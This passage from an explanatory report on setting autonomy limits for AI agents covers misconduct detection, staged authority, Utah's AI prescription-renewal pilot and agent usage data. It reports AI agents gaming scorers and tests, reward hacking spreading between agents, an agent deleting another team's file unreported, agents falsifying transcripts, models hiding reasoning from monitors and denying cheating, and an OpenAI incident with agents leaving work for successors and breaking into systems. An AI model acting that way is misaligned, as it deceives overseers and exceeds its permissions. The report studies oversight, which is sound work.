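It's unclear how much limiting each agent's running time would have helped. The agent that started the main board passed its findings to another with the same task and a much larger budget, so the project did not depend on one long run. But activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once on July 12. Shorter runs would probably have slowed the attack, but OpenAI would also have had to stop agents from leaving work for their successors.

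The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators state that, apart from what they flag in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because so many of the tasks were impossible, the incident is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

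### How often do agents cheat on ordinary tasks?

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, an agent cheated if it tampered with the scorer, reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A check on free space would have passed the agent immediately.

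Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

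A low rate of cheating is valuable, but how soon someone notices the cheating also matters. An agent that completes 200 tasks a day and cheats on 62.8% of them would cheat about 126 times in a day. At 0.8%, it would cheat 1.6 times a day, which would add up to 144 times if nobody noticed for 90 days. Rates from test scenarios won't exactly match those on a company's own tasks, and a single rate gives a deleted file the same weight as a fudged score.

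Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

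Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat was only a partial remedy, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents' shared record therefore needs cleaning as well as their results. Delay can also do more harm than the 200-task example suggests, because the rate itself may rise while nobody intervenes.

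Better test environments can remove many opportunities to cheat. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple changes to the environment lowered the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. However, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. If this holds outside the benchmark, a company should not assume that an agent that behaved well on easier work will behave as well on harder work.

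### Can supervisors rely on visible reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of misconduct. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a second OpenAI case, in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later. Rein, who works at METR, observes that current systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do and leave plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs.

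That evidence is incomplete. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, so a monitor looking for one would find nothing in the other 28%. The rationales that did appear often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which could mislead a monitor that trusts the agent's account.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. They did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. Reading the models' reasoning did not expose every case. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. The Institute cautions that such cheating doesn't show a humanlike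 intention to deceive.

The Institute reported in December 2026 that recent frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A company that relies on reading its agents' reasoning could therefore take longer to notice misconduct after upgrading to a better model, even if the new model's results are just as quick to check. The company should measure that delay again before it extends the unsupervised interval.

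Supervisors can rely less on visible reasoning by keeping records that the agent doesn't write, such as the logs of the databases and websites it contacts. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as carefully as any other security-critical system, because a record that an agent can alter is weak evidence about that agent. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident support this argument, although the agents managed only small changes.

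### The reduced-supervision paradox

A company that leaves an agent alone still has to verify what the agent does. The agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but the company then depends more on the permissions, records and checks that replace their attention. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the "reduced-supervision paradox" in *When Agents Act Unwatched*.

Suppose an airline employee approves every booking an agent proposes. The employee can notice a wrong name or date before the customer pays. If the airline removes this step, someone must decide in advance which accounts the agent may use and how much it may spend. While the agent works, a program must compare each booking with the customer's request and be able to stop the payment. Afterwards, someone has to deal with mistakes and give passengers a way to dispute them, including passengers who never used the agent.

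Shi and DiFranzo checked which of these arrangements a reader could identify in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools the agent used to act, and 37 clearly described monitoring or records of its actions. Only six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described a validator independent of the agent, two explained how to repair a mistake, and one offered people a way to challenge a decision.

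Most of the others mentioned reviews or safeguards without enough detail to show how they worked. One researcher did the main coding, and the sample was not random. The counts also cover only what developers choose to describe, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Still, the counts suggest that a buyer who reads the documentation will usually learn much more about what an agent can do than about who can stop it.

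Detailed records can take a lot of work to analyse afterwards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI processing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made errors and sometimes described misconduct too charitably, which is also a problem for anyone who uses AI judges to supervise other agents. The attack was over before this work began, so the investigators could only explain the harm.

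Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate people's attention on actions that are consequential, are hard to undo or affect people other than the user. They don't recommend asking people to approve every step, because frequent requests lead people to click without thinking. On this view, whether a check happens before the agent makes a payment, sends a message or deletes something matters more than how many hours the agent runs unwatched.

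### Which delay should a limit follow?

The time until someone notices misconduct can be much longer or much shorter than feedback latency.

| Agent's work | When the result is known | When someone could notice misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing up storage | Seconds | When another team looks for a file the agent deleted |
| Updating software tests | Minutes | When a colleague reads the changes or a bug appears |
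| Screening job applicants | Months | Minutes, if a program monitors which records the agent opens |
| ExploitGym tasks | When the scorer marks the answer | Days, in July 2026 |

A limit based only on feedback latency would give the storage agent a long leash and keep the hiring agent on a short one. A limit based only on misconduct would do the reverse, and could let a perfectly obedient hiring agent make poor choices for months. Both kinds of harm build up until someone intervenes, so a rough estimate has to include both:

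hourly harm = (error rate × damage per hour × feedback latency) + (misconduct rate × damage per hour × time until someone stops it)

Suppose a coding agent makes 0.05 ordinary errors an hour, and each does $10 of damage an hour until tests reveal it one hour later. These errors cost 50 cents per hour of work. The agent also breaks a serious rule once every 1,000 hours, and each violation does $1,000 of damage an hour for the 100 hours it takes someone to stop it. These violations cost 0.001 × $1,000 × 100, or $100 per hour of work. Instant tests would save at most 50 cents per hour of work, while halving the time it takes to stop violations would save $50.

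The limit should depend on whichever delay allows more harm to build up. For an agent with broad access to other systems, that will often be the delay in stopping misconduct, even if the company can check results quickly. For an agent that can't affect anything outside its task, feedback latency is the better guide, but only if the isolation holds, and OpenAI wrongly thought it had isolated its ExploitGym agents.

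The second delay should run until someone stops the agent, because a fast agent can still do a lot after monitoring flags it. In the case that Rein cites, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't end the run until two and a half hours later.

This delay is also hard to measure, since a company can't date misconduct it hasn't discovered. It could estimate the delay by planting harmless violations in some runs and timing how long its staff and monitoring systems take to stop the agent. Real violations may take longer to spot, so the company should treat the measured time as a minimum.

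## How do reversible steps and staged authority change the limit?

A company can let an agent handle a few cases alone, wait for the results, and then decide whether to allow more, but the agent does less useful work in the meantime. Economists have shown that the value of waiting depends on whether the company can undo its decision and whether it will learn anything by waiting.

### What is it worth to wait?

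In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people preserve the land this year, they can still develop it next year, but they can't undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this choice reduces the value of developing, even for someone indifferent to risk, provided that better information may arrive later. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year, and showed that planners who replace uncertain results with their averages make irreversible choices too readily. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

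Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory now gives up the chance to build it later with better information, so the factory should earn enough to cover that loss as well as the construction cost. Unlike building a factory, giving an agent more authority is a decision the company can reverse the next day, though it can't always take back the payments the agent has made by then.

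Suppose an agent proposes a new way of billing a company's customers. The change has an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $300,000 because customers leave. In thousands of dollars, acting now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

The company could first run a pilot that costs 5 and reveals whether the change is good. The delay would cut the gain to 90, but the company could drop a bad change before it did any damage. Waiting is therefore worth

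0.8 × 90 − 5 = 67

The pilot makes the company 47 better off on average. But if the pilot reveals nothing, waiting and then acting is worth only 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 − 5 = 7, which is less than acting at once. Waiting has option value only if the information arrives before the company commits.

Most pilots reveal only some of the problems. If this pilot catches a share q of bad changes and never rejects a good one, it is worth 7 + 60q, which beats acting at once if it catches more than about 22% of bad changes. Even a crude pilot can be worthwhile when the possible loss is large, although missing 20% of bad changes would still lower this pilot's value from 67 to 55.

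The pilot's value also depends on its length. If each month of waiting takes another 10 off the gain, a pilot of m months is worth 75 − 8m. If the pilot would take seven months or more, acting at once is better. But if a bad change would lose 500 instead of 300, acting at once has an expected loss of 20, and the pilot is worthwhile if it takes no more than just over nine months. If it would take longer, the company should leave its billing unchanged. When feedback is slow, the best choice can therefore be either to act immediately or not to act at all, depending on how much a bad change would lose.

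Reversible steps reduce the need to wait. If the company could undo a bad change at a total loss of 30, acting at once would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than the pilot. This assumes someone always discovers the problem in time. If the company caught only half of bad changes while it could still undo them, acting at once would be worth 47, and the pilot would again be better.

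### Releasing authority in stages

Staged authority means giving an agent more freedom in steps, each depending on results that people have already observed. Investors, medical researchers and software developers have long done something similar.

| Practice | What people observe at each stage | What triggers the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital paid in rounds | Progress towards targets, such as a working prototype or first sales | Investors decide that the company's prospects justify more money |
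| Clinical trials with interim analyses | Deaths, side effects and benefits in each group of patients | The results have not crossed a limit, set in advance, for stopping the trial |
| Software released to a few users first | Crashes, errors and delays, compared with the old version | The new version does no worse over a set period |

In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers studied 794 companies and found that investors left less time between funding rounds in industries with few tangible assets and high research spending. Buildings and machines keep some resale value if a company fails, while money spent on research is usually gone. Investors also find it harder to judge what managers are doing with a research budget. They therefore reviewed companies more often when they could recover less money and had more trouble monitoring managers,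 even though the final result, such as a stock-market listing, might be years away. The findings suggest that investors cope with slow outcomes by paying for progress on early targets, which are proxy signals with all the weaknesses of other proxies. The data don't establish that shorter gaps between rounds made the companies more successful.

In medical research, an independent committee examines a trial's data at planned points and can stop the trial if it is harming patients or has already produced a clear answer. Researchers set the thresholds for stopping in advance because repeated looks raise the risk of being misled by chance. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests the accumulated data five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Many trials therefore require extremely strong evidence at the first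 look and something close to the usual standard at the last. A manager who checks an agent's results every morning and expands its authority after the first good one makes the mistake these rules are meant to prevent.

In the heart-drug trial in which more treated patients died than untreated ones, an interim analysis led the monitoring board to stop two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989, earlier than planned. Interim analyses protect fewer people when outcomes are slow. If researchers enrol 1,000 patients over ten months and each outcome takes a year to appear, every patient will have joined before the first result arrives.

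Staged, reversible releases are usually easiest in software. Developers might give a new version to 1% of a million users, compare its errors with the old version's, and then move to 10%. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 would reach about ten people in the first stage, compared with about 1,000 if everyone got the new version at once, and a program can restore the old version automatically. This works well for crashes, which appear within minutes, but a change that gradually drives users away could pass every stage before anyone noticed.

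### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged authority where mistakes could injure people. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's system can renew 192 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

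A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system compares the photo with the dispensing records in Surescripts, a prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The three phases appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

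| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | New measures in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | How often the system approves, how often doctors agree, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction and time taken |

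Under the agreement, the system could send prescriptions without prior approval after 250 patients, and doctors would stop reviewing every case after 1,250. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on the list of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

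The agreement names its measures but sets no pass marks, such as how often doctors must agree with the system before phase two can begin. The Utah Department of Commerce set them in its later agreement with Legion, a company whose system renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before moving to monthly random samples. This allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. If the system passed the first phase with four disagreements, the state could be 95% confident only that the true disagreement rate was below about 4%.

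Soon after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, dated April 20. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before the pharmacy received it, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, so 250 patients is a minimum and the state judges whether the pilot can advance.

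The pilot then stayed in phase one much longer than one might expect from a count of 250. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Fierce Healthcare reported that phase one was still under way seven months after the launch. Utah has meanwhile approved more companies. On October 9, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

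### What has phase one measured?

Over the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

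The 97% figure is somewhat generous. Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first doctor hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. But 91% isn't necessarily a poor result. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as with one another. Doctronic's rate would have missed Legion's 98% mark, but a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't necessarily found a mistake, and Legion covers a narrower group of medicines.

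About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. But a doctor had approved every renewal that patients received, so this is evidence about the doctors and the system working together. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, which is better evidence about what the system would have done alone. These are the company's own ratings, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

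Phase one resembles a shadow run, except that the doctors see the system's recommendation before they decide, which may make them more likely to agree. They also judge the renewal on the information the system has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists what a dispensing record can leave out, including recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or another doctor's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these things, the system and the reviewing doctor may both miss them, and their agreement would hide the error.

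The Office considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record, or a free video appointment, for renewal. It decided that Doctronic should recommend these instead and record why patients decline, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also expected a requirement to add little safety, since the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and doctors were reviewing every renewal. Neither reason is entirely convincing. The memorandum includes metformin and statins among its examples of where laboratory results matter, yet both are on the list, and doctors review renewals in advance only during phase one.

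The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide, one of the two drugs that the heart trial had stopped in 1989. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. The Office reconsidered after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised several of the drugs. Later slides from the state show that one drug was removed. Phase one's measures weren't designed to find this kind of problem, because a doctor and an AI system can agree on a renewal that neither should make without an examination.

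For some other drugs, the Office proposed limits that depend on how harm develops. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban would initially get a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90 and have a review twice a year after that. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter. These rules limit how much medicine a patient can take before someone checks for bleeding, bone loss or other harm that develops slowly. They are closer to a limit based on feedback latency than the 250-patient count is, because doctors could complete that count before any patient had finished a 90-day supply.

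### How latency sets the pace

The length of each stage depends on how many results a company needs and how long each takes. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record. For small p, the answer is close to

upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

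If doctors found no serious errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the upper bound on the true rate would be 1.2%, or 12 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the bound would fall to 0.24%. The disagreements over how many cases doctors review matter because, if no serious errors were found, reviewing all 1,000 patients in phase two would give a bound of 0.3% for that phase, while reviewing a 10% sample would give a bound of 3%.

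A company also has to wait for the last result. If an agent handles 50 cases a day and each result takes 30 days, the first 250 cases take five days, and the company has all the results on day 35. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 cases, or 60 days of work and 30 days of waiting. The table gives the total for different delays at the same pace.

| Upper bound | Clean results needed | Immediate results | 30 days' delay | One year's delay |
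|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 250 | 5 days | 35 days | 370 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 days | 90 days | 425 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 600 days | 630 days | 965 days |

In the early stages, a company needs few results, so most of the time is spent waiting for them. When the bounds are very strict, the number of cases matters more. A company that wants to move faster should therefore look for earlier signals at first and for more cases later.

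The agent can slow down or pause while the company waits for results. If it continues at 50 cases a day, it will have handled 1,750 cases by day 35, and 1,500 of them will have no result yet. Pausing after the first 250 would give the company the same evidence on day 35 with far less exposure, although it would delay the evidence for the next stage.

This suggests a way to set the limit. Suppose a company will accept at most three failures among cases whose results are still unknown, even if the failure rate is at its upper bound. After n clean results the bound is 3 ÷ n, so the agent may have up to n cases open at once. With 250 clean results, it can open 250 cases. If all of those succeed, it will have 500 clean results and may open 500 more. The limit doubles each time a full batch succeeds.

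At this rate, going from 250 open cases to 8,000 takes five batches. If results take a day and the agent can start each batch at once, it gets there in less than a week. With a 30-day delay it takes 150 days, and with a one-year delay, five years. Slow verification therefore delays increases in the limit but doesn't permanently cap it. The rule restricts the number of unresolved cases, not the length of a run, but an agent at its limit must pause until more results arrive.

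A single failure doesn't have to send the agent back to the beginning. With one failure in n cases, the upper bound is about 4.7 ÷ n, so the company would need about 395 cases to reach 1.2%. The company should decide beforehand how many failures it will accept, for the same reason medical researchers set their limits in advance.

### Where staging falls short

Small stages are unlikely to reveal rare harms. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a fatal reaction, there would be a 97.5% chance of seeing none among 250 patients and an 88% chance of seeing none among 1,250. The later sampling might not help much either. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 contained a serious error, doctors who sampled 5% of the renewals would see such an error about once every 20 months. Random samples work well for estimating how often common errors occur, but finding rare ones requires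 more targeted methods, such as following up patients on the riskiest drugs or looking for later hospital admissions.

The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that early cases resemble later ones. The first volunteers may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among Doctronic's users. Averages can also hide differences between drugs. With 192 medicines and 250 patients, a typical medicine might come up only once or twice, so a clean overall record would be weak evidence about any one medicine.

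Agents may change between stages. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations from Doctronic's system overly cautious, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. Out of 1,000 requests, the system passes 280 to doctors, who consider about 87 safe to renew and 193 properly escalated. A looser system should approve the 87, but it may also approve some of the 193, and the existing results contain no renewals of that kind. State officials welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns in the same article that companies may be able to change a tool considerably after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

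Frequent updates can make a strict standard impossible to meet. Suppose a company replaces its model every 60 days and counts only results from the current version. At 50 cases a day with a 30-day delay, it will have 1,500 results by the time it replaces the model, so its bound can't fall below 0.2%. If results take 60 days or longer, it will have none. The company could keep the old results after a minor update if the new version makes the same decisions on a large set of past cases. After a major update, it should return to an earlier stage.

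Other effects appear only at full scale. A pharmacist who sees ten AI renewals a week may question an odd one, but might not if hundreds arrive every day. If many clinics used the same system, one fault could affect all their patients at once, whereas individual doctors tend to make different mistakes. No pilot with a few hundred patients could measure either effect. Expanding in small steps gives people a chance to notice them, but Christiano's warning about gradual deterioration applies here too, because each expansion can look harmless.

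Critics of staging can also argue that waiting does harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and notes that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Faster renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but nobody knows how many. About three months into the pilot, the Office reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Without that evidence, it can't estimate how much harm its caution causes.

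In this case, staying in phase one probably costs less than those estimates suggest, because patients can still renew their medicines through the system. The main cost is the doctors' time. If a review takes five minutes and a doctor costs $150 an hour, dropping the review saves $12.50 per renewal. If the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 1.2%, a review that reliably catches them could be worth its cost when an error does more than about $1,000 of harm. With a bound of 0.1%, that threshold rises to $12,500. A serious drug reaction can easily cost more than that, so the state would have good reason to keep the reviews well beyond 250 patients, if doctors can detect the serious errors.

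## Who limits agents' autonomy today, and on what grounds?

The people who use AI agents mostly decide how closely to supervise them, starting from the developer's default settings. One exception is in Utah, where the state decides when an AI system may renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

### How long do users leave agents alone?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. It measures the length of a turn, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so better models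 are probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious tasks.

New users let Claude Code act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. However, they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

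The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses give a person a chance to check the work, but they happen only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

To look beyond coding, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. Because the sample counts actions rather than deployments, it is weighted heavily toward coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Claude also tended to report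 human involvement where there was none, and it could not distinguish real actions from tests.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of how long an agent works unsupervised, because a user may watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish or accept twenty short turns without reading any of them. The study also doesn't record when the work's real result became known or how much harm mistakes did, so it can't show whether people let agents run longer where feedback is quick. Anthropic does note that software is unusually easy to test before release, and expects that people may be slower to relax supervision where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

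Anthropic argues that users allow agents less autonomy than the models could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, though it acknowledges that this can't be compared directly with the length of a turn. At that success rate, users who keep the agent on shorter tasks aren't necessarily too cautious. Data from Anthropic's own staff is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

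Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made around 80% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. People who knew the subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, while novices got about five. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably includes many of the longest unattended runs. It also doesn't track what happened to the work after the session, such as whether anyone used the code.

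In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission and started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. The company then made an automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions by hand again. The limit for these users now depends on how dangerous each action looks, not on how long the agent has been running or how soon anyone will know whether the work was good.

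### Why workers and employers may want different limits

A worker who delegates a task to an AI saves effort at once, while the employer bears much of the loss if the work is wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what a rational worker does in this position. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is

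success = (1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × f × w

where w is the worker's success rate by hand, a is the AI's, and f is the chance that the check finds an error the AI has made. The three parts are work done by hand, AI work that was right to begin with, and AI mistakes that the worker found and fixed. More effort raises f, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the last.

The worker and the institution both gain from success and lose from failure, but by different amounts. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, in arbitrary units. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and 30% of the worker's effort is subtracted from its payoff. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 2 units of the worker's effort, a full check takes 1 and using the AI takes none. By hand, the worker's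 payoff after subtracting effort is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2 = 2.5. The table adds the other options for two workers, one poor at finding AI errors and one good at it.

| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks fully, finding 17% of errors | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates and checks fairly thoroughly, finding 59% of errors | 4.1 | 8.6 |

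The poor checker does best by delegating everything and checking nothing, although the institution would prefer the work done by hand. When the worker is good at checking, delegating and checking is best for the worker and also benefits the institution. Even then, the worker stops at 72% of full effort, because the benefit to the worker of checking further would not justify the effort. The institution would get 9.0 from a full check.

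In the model, a worker's best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, except in ties, so a small change in the AI can reverse that choice. If the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, the poor checker would work by hand and the institution's payoff would be 6.9. At 65%, the worker would delegate everything and the payoff would drop to 4.9. It wouldn't recover until the AI succeeded about 73% of the time. A better AI can therefore leave an institution worse off for a while, even if nobody is lazy or mistaken about the AI's abilities.

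Huang and colleagues consider training workers to check better and changing their incentives. In this example, the institution would have to raise the worker's loss per failure from 6 to more than 12 before the poor checker went back to working by hand.

The basic model covers a single task with no delay, but slow feedback would probably widen the disagreement between worker and employer. When the real result isn't available yet, the same effort spent on checking finds fewer errors. A worker may also have changed jobs before a failure is discovered, and so have less to lose. Both effects make unchecked delegation more attractive to the worker, which gives an employer more reason to set the limit rather than leave it to the worker when results are slow.

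### Should design or evidence set the level?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision and describes five levels of it.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
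| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works for longer periods, asking for feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs approval at critical points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works without approval while the user watches |

Roboticists often define autonomy as the ability to operate without a human for a long time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from that definition but drops the duration and considers only how involved the user is. An agent that needs approval for every payment could therefore be at level four whether it runs for an hour or a week. The paper suggests that level one suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, but it aims to describe the options, not to prescribe one. It also proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers would know how an agent behaves.

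Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, would tie authority to evidence. A financial institution should delegate a decision only as long as it keeps enough evidence to explain how the agent made it and to reproduce the process. Han calls any shortfall the "verifiability gap":

gap = verification required − verification available

The more authority an agent has, the more evidence the bank needs to support its use. An agent that summarises a loan application needs little evidence behind it, because a person still decides, but one that refuses the loan needs much more. The gap is the evidence the bank still lacks, and it is zero if the bank has more than it needs. If there is a gap, the bank must keep better records or give the agent less authority.

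A routine model update can remove the evidence needed to check an earlier decision. In one of Han's experiments, an update to a credit model moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, so an auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. Han therefore wants institutions to renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially.

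Verification in this sense doesn't check whether the decision was right. A bank could perfectly explain and reproduce its refusal of a loan that the applicant would have repaid. Han also found a system that had stopped distinguishing between applicants, even though its decisions were perfectly reproducible.

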